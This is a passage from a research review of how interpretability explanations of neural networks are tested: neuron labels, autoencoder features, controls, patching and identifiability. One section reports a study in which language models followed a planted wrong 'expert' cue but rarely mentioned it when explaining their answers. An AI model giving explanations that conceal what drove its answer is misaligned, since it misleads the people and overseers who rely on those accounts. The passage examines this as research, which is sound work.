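A label can also fit all the text a researcher has tried but fail on other text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a Google language model. The sentences that activated it most differed by source. On the website Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, they began with dates, and in novels, they described people taking things out of bags and pockets. Each collection of text would have supported a convincing label on its own.

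They repeated this with other neurons and four collections of text. Two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten top sentences, and both found one in 80% of the sets. But the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections. The top sentences for random directions in BERT's activity also had a pattern in 82% of cases, compared with 14% for sentences picked at random. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that direction for anything. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) cites similar findings for features from untrained networks.

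Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, the four collections occupy different regions of BERT's activity, so each collection's top sentences come from a different region. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar activity, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Third, some people see patterns too readily, since one annotator found 1.6 patterns per set and another found 0.56.

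Some patterns did hold in all four collections. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activity rose. Chance alone would produce such a trend in one collection 1.7% of the time, and in all four almost never. These trends cover the whole range of activity and would be hard to see in the ten sentences that activate the neuron most.

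### Testing effects and roles

Huang and colleagues also used interchange interventions to test whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. They ran a model on a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" but replaced the chosen neurons' values with those from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer "2001".

For several common concepts, including numbers, verbs and places, the researchers picked the neurons whose labels matched the concept best. On most tasks, these neurons changed the answer no more often than the same number of random neurons, and only those picked by labels about numbers did better. The relevant neurons did exist, because neurons picked for how closely their activity followed the relevant words changed the answer far more often. These groups contained hundreds of neurons, and no single neuron was enough on any task.

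The labels may still correctly describe the inputs the neurons respond to, because a neuron can respond to years while contributing only slightly to the answer. But using the labels to choose which neurons to edit would have worked about as well as choosing at random.

Bills and colleagues had also proposed a score that involves an intervention. They replaced a neuron's real activity with the activity that GPT-4 had predicted from the label, and calculated

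ablation score = 1 − D(predicted activity) / D(average activity)

where D, as in the copy suppression formula, is the average distance from the original model's output. This gives more weight to mistakes that affect the output. But it is still a test of whether the label predicts the neuron's activity, since the label doesn't have to specify what effect that activity has. It was also expensive, so they mostly used the correlation.

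A more direct test is to predict which tokens become more likely. *From Input to Output* (2026) strengthens a feature on passages where it is already active and adds up all the increases in logits. The score depends on the share of this total that comes from tokens the description covers, with a penalty for covered tokens whose logits fall. If the increases add up to 10 and covered tokens account for 7, the coverage is 70%.

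A claim about a feature's role has to name another component. Suppose a researcher thinks the full-stop neuron helps a particular attention head count sentences. With path patching, the researcher can change the neuron's activity only in that head's input, then prompt the model for the number of sentences in the text. The answer should change, but the model should still predict a capital letter after each full stop. The description "full stops" alone doesn't predict these results.

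### How scoring changed in 2025 and 2026

Two quicker tests have become common alternatives to simulation. In "detection", a language model reads a label and a passage and judges whether they match. In "fuzzing", the passage has some tokens marked, and the model judges whether those tokens match the label.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores themselves. They took a correct label and either removed half of the inputs it covered or added the same number of wrong ones. A good score should fall in both cases. Only five of 18 scoring methods passed, including ordinary correlation. Correlation on a mixture of top and random passages, which Bills and colleagues had used, failed because it fell for only about 60% of neurons when wrong inputs were added. That explains how labels with high scores could do badly in the test by Huang and colleagues.

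Balanced accuracy, which is common in fuzzing, also failed. It averages the share of active inputs and the share of inactive inputs that the label classifies correctly. Suppose a feature is active on 10 passages out of 10,000, and its label covers those 10 and 10 others. The feature is inactive on half the passages the label covers, but the label's balanced accuracy is still 99.95%, because it correctly classifies all 10 active passages and 9,980 of the 9,990 inactive ones.

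A scorer might not need the label. Chen examined fuzzing scores for GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. The software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in inactive passages and 1.9 in active ones. A rule that only counted the marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that read the labels reached 0.838. This rule relied on advance information about how many marks the inactive passages had. A rule without that information still reached 0.902 on 500 other features, against 0.844 for the language models.

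If a rule can get a high score without the label, the score alone is weak evidence for the label. Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, though, and didn't show that published rankings of features are wrong. On ordinary passages without such clues, simulations by one commercial model had an average correlation of 0.331 when it was given the right labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. The labels therefore helped, but much less than the scores on Neuronpedia suggest.

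When a label covers a passage that doesn't activate a feature, the label may be too broad, or the feature may be unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these possibilities by leaving out the label. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked it for ten similar ones. Among 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. People judged 79% of the passages that didn't activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% for real examples. So for many of these features, people couldn't see a difference that a better label might describe.

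Some researchers now also write labels from a wider range of examples. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a language model passages from every level of a feature's activity, including none, and then tests whether the model can use the label to predict the level for 50 documents. This test should catch a label that fits only the strongest activations. It is less likely to catch the "2000 and 2001" mistake, because a small sample of inactive documents will rarely include "2001".

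### What the guarantees assume

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) proved the first mathematical guarantees for labels in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call a label "faithful" if it closely matches a neuron's activity, which is different from the faithfulness of a circuit.

Their method picks the best label from a fixed list C after testing every label on n inputs. If the score is accuracy, meaning the share of inputs that the label classifies correctly, then with probability at least 1 − δ every label on the list satisfies

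|measured score − true score| ≤ √( ln(2|C| / δ) / (2n) )

where |C| is the number of labels. With 1,000 labels, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.023. The true score of the chosen label is therefore at most 0.046 below that of the best label on the list.

The chosen label may still be poor, because the whole list may be. Accuracy is also a bad score for neurons that are rarely active. If a neuron is active on 5% of images, a label that covers nothing has an accuracy of 95%. A better choice is intersection over union, one of the five scores that passed the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues. It divides the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and fit the label by the number that do at least one of these. Only inputs in the second group count towards n, so if there are 500 of them, the margin grows to about 0.10.

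The second guarantee concerns stability. Yan and colleagues draw 100 new samples from the same images, allowing repeats, and find the best label for each sample. They then collect labels, starting with the most frequent, until these account for at least 95 of the 100 results. The guarantee gives a minimum probability that this set contains the right label. It assumes that the right label is on the original list and that its true score exceeds every other label's by a fixed margin. The second assumption is doubtful when a list contains near-synonyms, such as "dog" and "puppy".

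Both guarantees also assume that the inputs are independent random draws from the kind of data the researcher cares about. For neuron 221, more questions from Quora would only make a label about songs look more certain, and resampling them would never produce the sentences with dates. Yan and colleagues worked with image models, but this limit also applies to text.

### Is the feature itself a settled object?

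So far the label has been in question and the feature has stayed fixed. But features from a sparse autoencoder depend on how researchers train it. The autoencoder turns a model's activity x into a list of feature activations f, and then uses f to reconstruct x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), and then x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets many of the entries to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b to reduce

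‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term measures the reconstruction error, S(f) is a penalty for using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so researchers set the number of features when they choose the number of columns.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2 small, including one with 768 features and one with 1,536. Two features counted as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions was above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. Of the 1,536 features in the larger autoencoder, 657, or about 43%, had no match in the smaller one. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine with the nearest feature in the smaller autoencoder was about 0.3.

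The exact share depends on the threshold, which the researchers set at 0.4 for another model. But adding all the unmatched features to the smaller autoencoder reduced its error by almost 10%, so those features contained information it lacked.

Larger autoencoders also combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might have six features and use two to represent a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine features even though they add no information. Leask and colleagues found signs of this by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke down an "Einstein" feature into features for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. These breakdowns are approximate, because the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the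 variation in the directions.

Autoencoders of the same size agreed much better, matching on 94% of features. Agreement may generally be lower than this. Barez and colleagues list differences between training runs among the known problems, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that autoencoders can behave alike without having the same features.

An explanation that names a single feature, such as "the Einstein feature makes the model mention physics", depends on the autoencoder that produced the feature. Changing activity along the Einstein direction still tests the model, because it alters the model itself, and the result holds for that direction whatever its label. But a positive result doesn't show that the model has a separate unit for Einstein, and the lack of a "make sure" feature in a small autoencoder doesn't show that the model has no representation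 of the phrase. A researcher who names a feature should specify the autoencoder and check whether the predicted effect also appears with one of a different size. The same applies to graphs built from many features.

Whether a label passes can depend on the size of the autoencoder. Tian and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" stays inactive on some relevant passages because a more specific one, such as "algebra", is active instead. The label "maths" could then have high precision in a small autoencoder and low precision in a larger one for the same language model.

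## What separates a tested explanation from one fitted to the results afterwards?

The same claim about the same network can be a tested explanation in one paper and a post-hoc story in another, depending on how the researchers arrived at it and whether they could have found out that it was wrong. A high score isn't enough to tell the two apart, because a claim can be too vague to fail, and a researcher can keep searching until some number looks good.

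### Stating what would count against the claim

Some philosophers make falsifiability part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability, but a claim can be falsifiable in principle even if the paper doesn't state which result would refute it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers usually leave out the assumptions that connect the experiment to the conclusion, which econometricians call identification assumptions. In the Louvre experiment, one such assumption is that the saved output works normally in its new prompt.

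Lin and Liu distinguish validation scores such as faithfulness, which measure what happened when researchers intervened, from identification assumptions, which give the reason for crediting the result to one mechanism instead of another.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found none with a dedicated section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five used a validation score to support a causal claim without separating the two, and another three did so partly. In a second audit, two people independently classified 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 of these papers relied on a validation score in this way, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the two classifiers.

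These counts deserve little weight. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, and only one person classified the first ten. In the second audit, the two people saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they would have missed any relevant section in the main text. They also agreed only 57% of the time on whether the authors had disclosed assumptions.

Several of the descriptions are also wrong. Lin and Liu say that Wang and colleagues patched ten attention heads, but the IOI circuit has 26. They say that Huang and colleagues ablated single neurons and assumed that these were the right units, but that study swapped the values of whole groups of neurons and found that no single neuron was enough. They say that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) assumes that the patched subspace is the only source of the effect, but the paper argues against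 that assumption. They also record no falsifiability test for Wang and colleagues, who ran a completeness test that counted against their own circuit.

Lin and Liu's recommendation doesn't depend on the counts. They ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and number its assumptions. Authors should test each main assumption, show how the conclusions would change without it, or name a finding that would count against it. They should also discuss what follows if the main assumptions are false. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate. Naming a finding that would count against an assumption matters more than having a separate heading, and Wang and colleagues named one without such a heading.

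### Matching the evidence to the claim

A specific claim can still go beyond its evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates several claims that researchers often conflate. The table applies four of them to the order of the two names in an IOI sentence. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activity.

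| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Researchers can decode it | A probe can tell from the residual stream which name came first |
| The network uses it | Changing it changes later activity or the output | Patching it makes the model give the other name |
| A component has a certain role | The change has the effects that this role predicts, and few others | The name movers attend to the other name, but the model still predicts a name |
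| The roles fit together in a certain way | Interventions on several components rule out other arrangements | Altering the duplicate-token heads no longer matters if the S-inhibition heads are held fixed |

Most of the support for these distinctions comes from neuroscience. Researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how people categorise the object. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The immediate failure is therefore better evidence of how a sudden loss disturbs the regions that depend on the silenced one than of what the silenced region does. The same concern applies to zero ablation in neural networks.

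An experiment on mice shows how to test an arrangement of parts. While a mouse waits to move, activity in both halves of a motor area predicts the movement. The two halves might maintain this activity independently or support each other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced both, it did not recover by the end of the waiting period. Together, these results suggest that either half can maintain the activity and restore it in the other, which silencing only one half could not have shown.

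Hu and colleagues also treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a neuron that responds to one thing should check whether the rest of the layer still carries that information without the neuron. They don't intend the steps to follow a fixed order, since evidence about how the parts fit together may show that the researcher started with the wrong parts. Their paper contains no new experiments and is mainly useful for judging how claims are worded. The claim that a layer represents the order of the names needs less evidence than the claim that it controls where the name movers attend, and a probe supports only the first.

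### Beating a matched control

A matched control changes only the thing the claim is about and keeps the rest of the test the same. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how much the match matters. It examines whether language models' explanations of their own answers draw on what caused those answers. The study first added a possible cause to each multiple-choice question, a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded that a particular option was correct. That option was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, this cue made three models choose the named option 64 to 68 percentage points more often than without it.

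The models were then asked why they had chosen that option, and they seldom mentioned the expert. The rate was 6.4% in Qwen3-8B and below 2% in the other two. This doesn't show that the explanation ignored the cue, because a model can be influenced by something it never mentions. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for an influence inside the models with three methods, each with its own control:

- **Attribution.** This method looks for a few components that carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation. The control is a random set of components of the same kinds from the same layers. The best components recovered 1.85 times as much of the effect as the random set, which fell short of the factor of 2 that the study required.
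- **Transport.** This method copies activity from the run in which the model answers into the run in which it explains. Doing so moved the measured output by 0.194. The control is to copy from a run whose cue named a different wrong option, and this moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect came from inserting activity from another run, whichever option the cue had named.
- **Recovered direction.** This method finds the direction in the model's activity that distinguishes one cued option from another, then removes the activity along it. One control is a random direction that matches the typical spread of the model's activity. A stricter control comes from the same fitting procedure after scrambling the labels that record which option each cue named.

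Eftekharizadeh gave up attribution and transport during development, so only the recovered direction reached the final test data. The score there was the movement of the model's next-token predictions, as a fraction of the movement that changing the cue itself would cause. To pass, the direction's effect had to differ clearly from zero, and the control's share of it had to be small:

R = |effect of the control direction| / |effect of the cue direction|

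The upper end of the 95% interval for R had to be below 0.5. The control's effect also had to stay within 10% of the effect of a real cue change.

The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B. The cue was easy to recover from the model's activity, with an R² of 0.95 on held-out questions, and the direction had a clearly larger effect than the random direction. But directions from scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect, so a researcher who had compared it only with the random direction would have reported a success. The direction's effect was also only about 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue.

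The scrambled control may be too strict. Eftekharizadeh points out that scrambling also changes which options the procedure compares. The scrambled directions still come from the same differences in activity, which all result from changing the cue, so they may contain information about the cue, mixed up between options. If so, the result shows that the effect isn't specific to a particular pair of options, but it doesn't show that the effect is unrelated to the cue.

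One test succeeded in a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. Eftekharizadeh replaced the activity along the direction with its value under the other cue, instead of removing it. The effect was only about 0.05% of the effect of really changing the cue, but it met every condition. An audit then found that these edits were about three times as large as those along the scrambled directions and twelve times as large as those along the random ones. Edits can differ in size even when every direction has the same length, because activity varies more along some directions than others. A larger edit may have a larger effect whatever information it carries. Changing the cue also changed both which option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the answer. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass together with both problems instead of changing the rule.

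A failed control shows only that one intervention, at one place in the model and with one measure, didn't provide evidence that the explanation uses the cue. The explanation might still depend on the cue through another direction or a non-linear pattern. The failure also doesn't establish the separate claim that the model makes up its reasons.

### Finding nothing where there is nothing to find

A matched control tests one result. Researchers can also test the method itself by applying it to a network that has learned nothing.

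In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the output. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same. Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would change the classifier's score, did change.

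They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks to memorise them. If a method gives much the same map for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, it can't be explaining how the images relate to those labels. Some of the maps still looked convincing, and an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced very similar pictures.

With two other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers. But the maps also mark whether each pixel counts for or against the classification, and these signs became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. A researcher who judged the maps by eye would have missed this change, so even a sanity check needs a suitable measure.

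Sparse autoencoders do worse on a check of this kind. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained them on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. They had another language model label 100 sampled features from each autoencoder, then scored the labels by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell close to chance only in a third condition, where each word entered the network as new random noise every time it occurred.

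The labels for the random networks may well be correct. A random network still passes on information about which word it has received, so a feature can be active on one word, and a label that names this word will score well. But a good label doesn't show that the network has learned to compute something. When Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature, they found that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in random models still responded to only one or a few. The scores also distinguished trained from random networks better in small models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found a clear difference.

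*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general test of this kind. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

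Their test applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A trained network therefore has to beat all 20 to pass at the usual 5% level. If one random network does as well, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

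Méloux and colleagues applied this test to probes. Probes could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance at every layer of BERT, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers significantly beat the random networks. For the locations of places on a map, the final layers of a small Pythia model did too. The test used only 20 random networks, so it could easily miss small differences.

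A probe that fails this test gives no evidence that training made the difference. The information may still be present, because the words of a review indicate its tone and a random network can transmit them. Méloux and colleagues call the test "a very low bar". Passing it rules out an untrained network as the source of the result, but not a rival explanation of the trained one.

### Does patching a subspace mislead?

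The same worry applies to interventions. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small that seemed to carry the order of the names in IOI sentences. When they replaced the layer's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

A network with three hidden values shows how this can happen. For an input x, the hidden values are (x, 0, x), and the output is

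y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The network passes x to the output through h₃. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. They call h₂ dormant because it is always 0, although it could affect the output if it changed.

Suppose we now patch from the input 5 into the input 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. You would expect this result from patching h₃, but the patch didn't change h₃. It switched on h₂ because of a difference between the inputs in h₁.

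Real MLP layers have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, the layer's last matrix turns 3,072 values into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the layer's activity can't affect its output. To check for this problem, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of their direction that has no effect on the matrix's output, and also patched the whole layer. They did the same with a direction in the residual stream, removing the part that has no effect on the name movers' queries. The table shows how much of the right name's lead over the wrong one each patch removed. At 100% the two names are level on average, and above 100% the wrong one is ahead.

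| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect came from the part that normally can't affect the output, and patching the entire layer slightly increased the lead. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects.

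In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion". Several of them helped develop distributed alignment search, the method that found these directions. They argue that real activity usually varies along some directions that later layers ignore, so a correct direction can also have a component that later layers ignore. In their view, the patches reveal facts about how the network represents information.

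Wu and colleagues argue that the check would reject even h₃ in the small example, but their counterexample fails because it omits a rescaling step. Removing the part of the h₃ direction that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. Makelov and colleagues, however, rescale the vector to length one. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make matters worse, but it restores the whole effect, because the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Still, the small network doesn't show that the check works, because the misleading direction also passes. With only one output, both directions leave the same vector after rescaling.

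Wu and colleagues' objection to the measure is more persuasive. The MLP direction made the model switch to the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. They note that a model could lose half of its lead by moving from a probability of 0.505 to 0.5025, without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, and that three with an effect of this size would switch the answer. GPT-2's lead is also large, with odds of about 33 to 1 on the right name, so losing nearly half of it is a real change.

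Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Such a direction may only insert the other prompt's answer, and we have no reason to expect it to work on other facts. This criticism doesn't apply to the IOI directions, which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

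The main disagreement is about what counts as part of the mechanism. An MLP layer could contain two patterns that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel out, and a patch that changes only one of them would then reveal a real part of the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible as a general account, because they expect to find such a direction in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components. They concede that the distinction between the misleading direction and the normal route is artificial in their small network, where relabelling the hidden values can turn one into the other. But in a real transformer, that relabelling would have to mix separate components.

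The two teams agree much more on their measurements than on their terms. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, intervening on the residual stream switched the answer in 70% of cases, but intervening on the MLP layer switched it in only 4%. Both results count against the claim that the model normally keeps the order of the names in the MLP layer. The weaker claim, that changing the layer's activity in a certain way can shift the answer, is true on either view. To make the stronger claim, a researcher should also patch the whole component and explain any direction that has a much larger effect than the component containing it.

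### Fixing choices in advance and predicting new cases

Even with a good control, a result may be due to luck if the researcher chose the layer, the measure or the control after seeing which worked. Suppose a researcher tries 20 layers, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

To avoid fitting the explanation to the results, Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into three groups, one for developing the methods, one for settling the remaining choices, and one for a single final analysis. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to recover, not the one where the intervention worked best. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the cue direction had an effect of +0.0018 in the second group, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. This would have looked like a discovery without the final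 group, where the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.

Researchers normally change a method during development, but if they replace it after it fails a final test, the same data can't provide an independent test of the replacement. Pre-registration, in which researchers publicly record their plan before they see the results, lets others check that the plan came first. Psychologists adopted it after many published findings failed to replicate. Méloux and colleagues recommend it for interpretability, where at least one team has pre-registered a study of how analytic choices affect results.

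New data also have to differ in relevant ways from the data used to fit the explanation. Sutter and colleagues found that a map can work on new sentences but fail on new names. Predicting the result of a different kind of experiment is a harder test, and the IOI circuit has passed one such test.

If the S-inhibition heads pass the order of the names to the name movers, as Wang and colleagues claim, we should be able to use the name movers to find the direction that carries this information. Without using the model's answers, Makelov and colleagues calculated which change to the residual stream would most strongly shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Patching along this direction reduced the right name's lead by 111.5% on average, and the model gave the wrong name in 45.1% of cases.

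They also trained a direction, the residual-stream direction in the table, using only the model's answers and no information about the heads. It switched the answer in 74.8% of cases. The cosine between the two directions was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. If the account of the name movers had merely been fitted to earlier results, we would have had little reason to expect this agreement. The account also correctly predicted where there would be no effect. Wang and colleagues had found no important contribution from the MLP layer, and patching the whole layer didn't weaken the answer.

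This success is limited to one model and one kind of sentence. It also supports the explanation of what the S-inhibition heads do more than the list of which heads they are. When Wu and colleagues searched for the order of the names in layer 8, leaving out head 6 or head 10 reduced their score the most, and these are the two heads in that layer that Wang and colleagues had identified as S-inhibition heads. But neither head could switch the answer alone, and the two together did so in fewer than 20% of cases. The other heads in the layer also seem to carry part of the information.

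## Can incompatible explanations of the same behaviour all pass the tests?

The account of the name movers correctly predicted the result of a new kind of experiment, but a rival account might have predicted it too. Testing one explanation at a time can't rule this out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) report in *Evaluating Explanations* that two teams studying the same algorithmic task published what appeared to be valid explanations of the same model, but proposed inconsistent mechanisms.

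### Identifiability

Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations. For a given behaviour and set of criteria, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria. If two incompatible explanations both meet them, the criteria give a researcher no reason to believe one over the other.

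Explanations can differ without being incompatible. "The induction head copies the token that followed A" and a description of the matrices that do the copying can both be true of one model, because they differ only in their level of detail. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if both try to explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, and they either propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The two versions of the induction circuit would be incompatible as accounts of the same heads, because the earlier head does a different job in each.

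### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues used networks so small that they could check candidates exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible sub-network on its own, with everything else deleted, and 85 of them always gave the right answer. For each of these, they worked forward through the layers, looking for logic gates that matched each neuron's activity. There were 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.
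- **Algorithm first.** They took two formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with a perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each formula.

A single neuron can be interpreted as several different logic gates. Its activity can take many values but a gate's output has only two, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off above which the neuron counts as "on". Suppose a neuron's activity is 2 when neither input is 1, 1 when one of them is, and 0 when both are. With a cut-off of 1.5, the neuron computes "neither", and with a cut-off of 0.5 it computes "not both". Méloux and colleagues list a neuron that fits both gates, depending on the cut-off. Each choice changes which gates the later neurons could be computing, so the possible interpretations of the network multiply.

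This also suggests that the totals overstate the disagreement. The description "the neuron counts the 1s" would cover both interpretations, but the search allowed only logic gates. In the same network, the formulas "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)" fit the same neurons and differ only in whether high activity counts as 1 or 0. There is still a real disagreement about where the network holds the value of "A or B", because two different neurons could hold it and both get a perfect score.

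The circuit search also tested only faithfulness. Some of the 85 circuits may be incomplete, like {P} in the earlier example with two redundant heads, and a completeness test would have eliminated those.

When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. In this experiment, the circuit-first figures are underestimates because the researchers skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

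The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute several gates at once, perhaps because it had fewer neurons to spare. This trend stopped at four gates. Language models have to do far more than four things, but they are vastly larger, so we can't infer from these experiments how many explanations to expect for them. XOR is also an unusually easy test to pass. It has four possible inputs, so only 16 pairs of base and source inputs, while a language task gives a wrong explanation many more chances to fail.

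Méloux and colleagues also tested one larger network, which tells handwritten 0s from 1s. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. But those layers had only three neurons each, so the result is still mostly evidence about small networks.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues did this for a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). The model sees five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The researchers varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran the search three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

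Their search method, ACDC, deletes a connection if doing so changes the output by less than a set amount. When two connections are redundant, a small change in the inputs can determine which one it keeps, even if the model works the same way.

The circuits differed. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.39 for circuits from the same frequency band and 0.37 for circuits from different bands. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in four of the five models. From these results alone, a researcher might conclude that the models have a separate mechanism for rare words.

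To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections found in only one condition and added them to the core that all five conditions shared. They then calculated

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on the original condition

A value near 1 means that the supposedly specialised connections help everywhere. In the largest model, the gains were 0.733 and 0.756, a ratio of 97%. The lowest ratio, in the smallest model, was 81%. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. In those models, activity copied from a run on words in one frequency band also worked in a run on words in another, with an interchange intervention accuracy of at least 0.94.

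To check that these tests can detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different parts for the two rules. In those models, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the result for word frequency more convincing, although a mechanism in a large model could be harder to detect than one in a model built for the purpose.

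The original condition kept a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers used zero ablation, but that also left the larger models barely able to do the task, so there was little left to measure. The circuits also don't specify the token position at which a connection matters, so the model could still treat rare words differently in ways the researchers would miss.

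### Scoring connections or whole components

Suppose a circuit includes the connection from head P to head Q, but not the one from P to R. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connection to Q, while source-level evaluation keeps all of P's outgoing connections, including the one to R. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies work at the level of whole components.

The choice between edge-level and source-level evaluation can greatly change the score. In the largest Pythia model, the core shared by all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level, but source-level evaluation raised this by 85 percentage points. The extra accuracy came from connections that were not in the proposed circuit. If two researchers propose different connections between the same heads, source-level evaluation gives both the same score, so it supports a claim about which heads matter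 but not about how they connect.

### Would two analysts file the same explanation?

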